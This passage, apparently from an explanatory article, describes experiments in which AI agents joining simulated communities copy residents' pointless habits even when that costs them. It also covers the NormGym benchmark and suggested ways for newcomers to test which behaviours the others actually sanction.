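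The researchers next made copying a disadvantage by limiting newcomers to 200 words and giving residents long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply, by more than half for the strongest component, which used Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models went on copying when it was against their interests. They contrast this with experiments in which young children copied fewer pointless actions once copying put them at a disadvantage. The word limit may account for part of the fall, since it makes some norms harder to follow, including one of the researchers' examples, which requires more than 400 words.

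*NormGym* seems to suggest the opposite. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms the model had already mastered, but gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned, such as pausing after every move. The model still achieved perfect joint success on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the norm. But an agent could copy the pause and still succeed, so the score would not show whether the model had done so. The red crosses also marked the exact move that broke the norm, whereas "No response." leaves the newcomer to work out what was wrong with a whole answer.

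Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether the community would have sanctioned a response without a particular behaviour. A newcomer can often test this by leaving out "velmish", keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the others still reply. A wrong guess leads to one refusal. The same experiment with lava carries a penalty of 100, so it makes sense to rely on physical knowledge there and experiment only with paint.

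Such experiments change only the newcomer's own behaviour. They can show that the residents punish anyone who steps on the white square, but not whether the same residents would have painted another square, or none, if their early history had been different.
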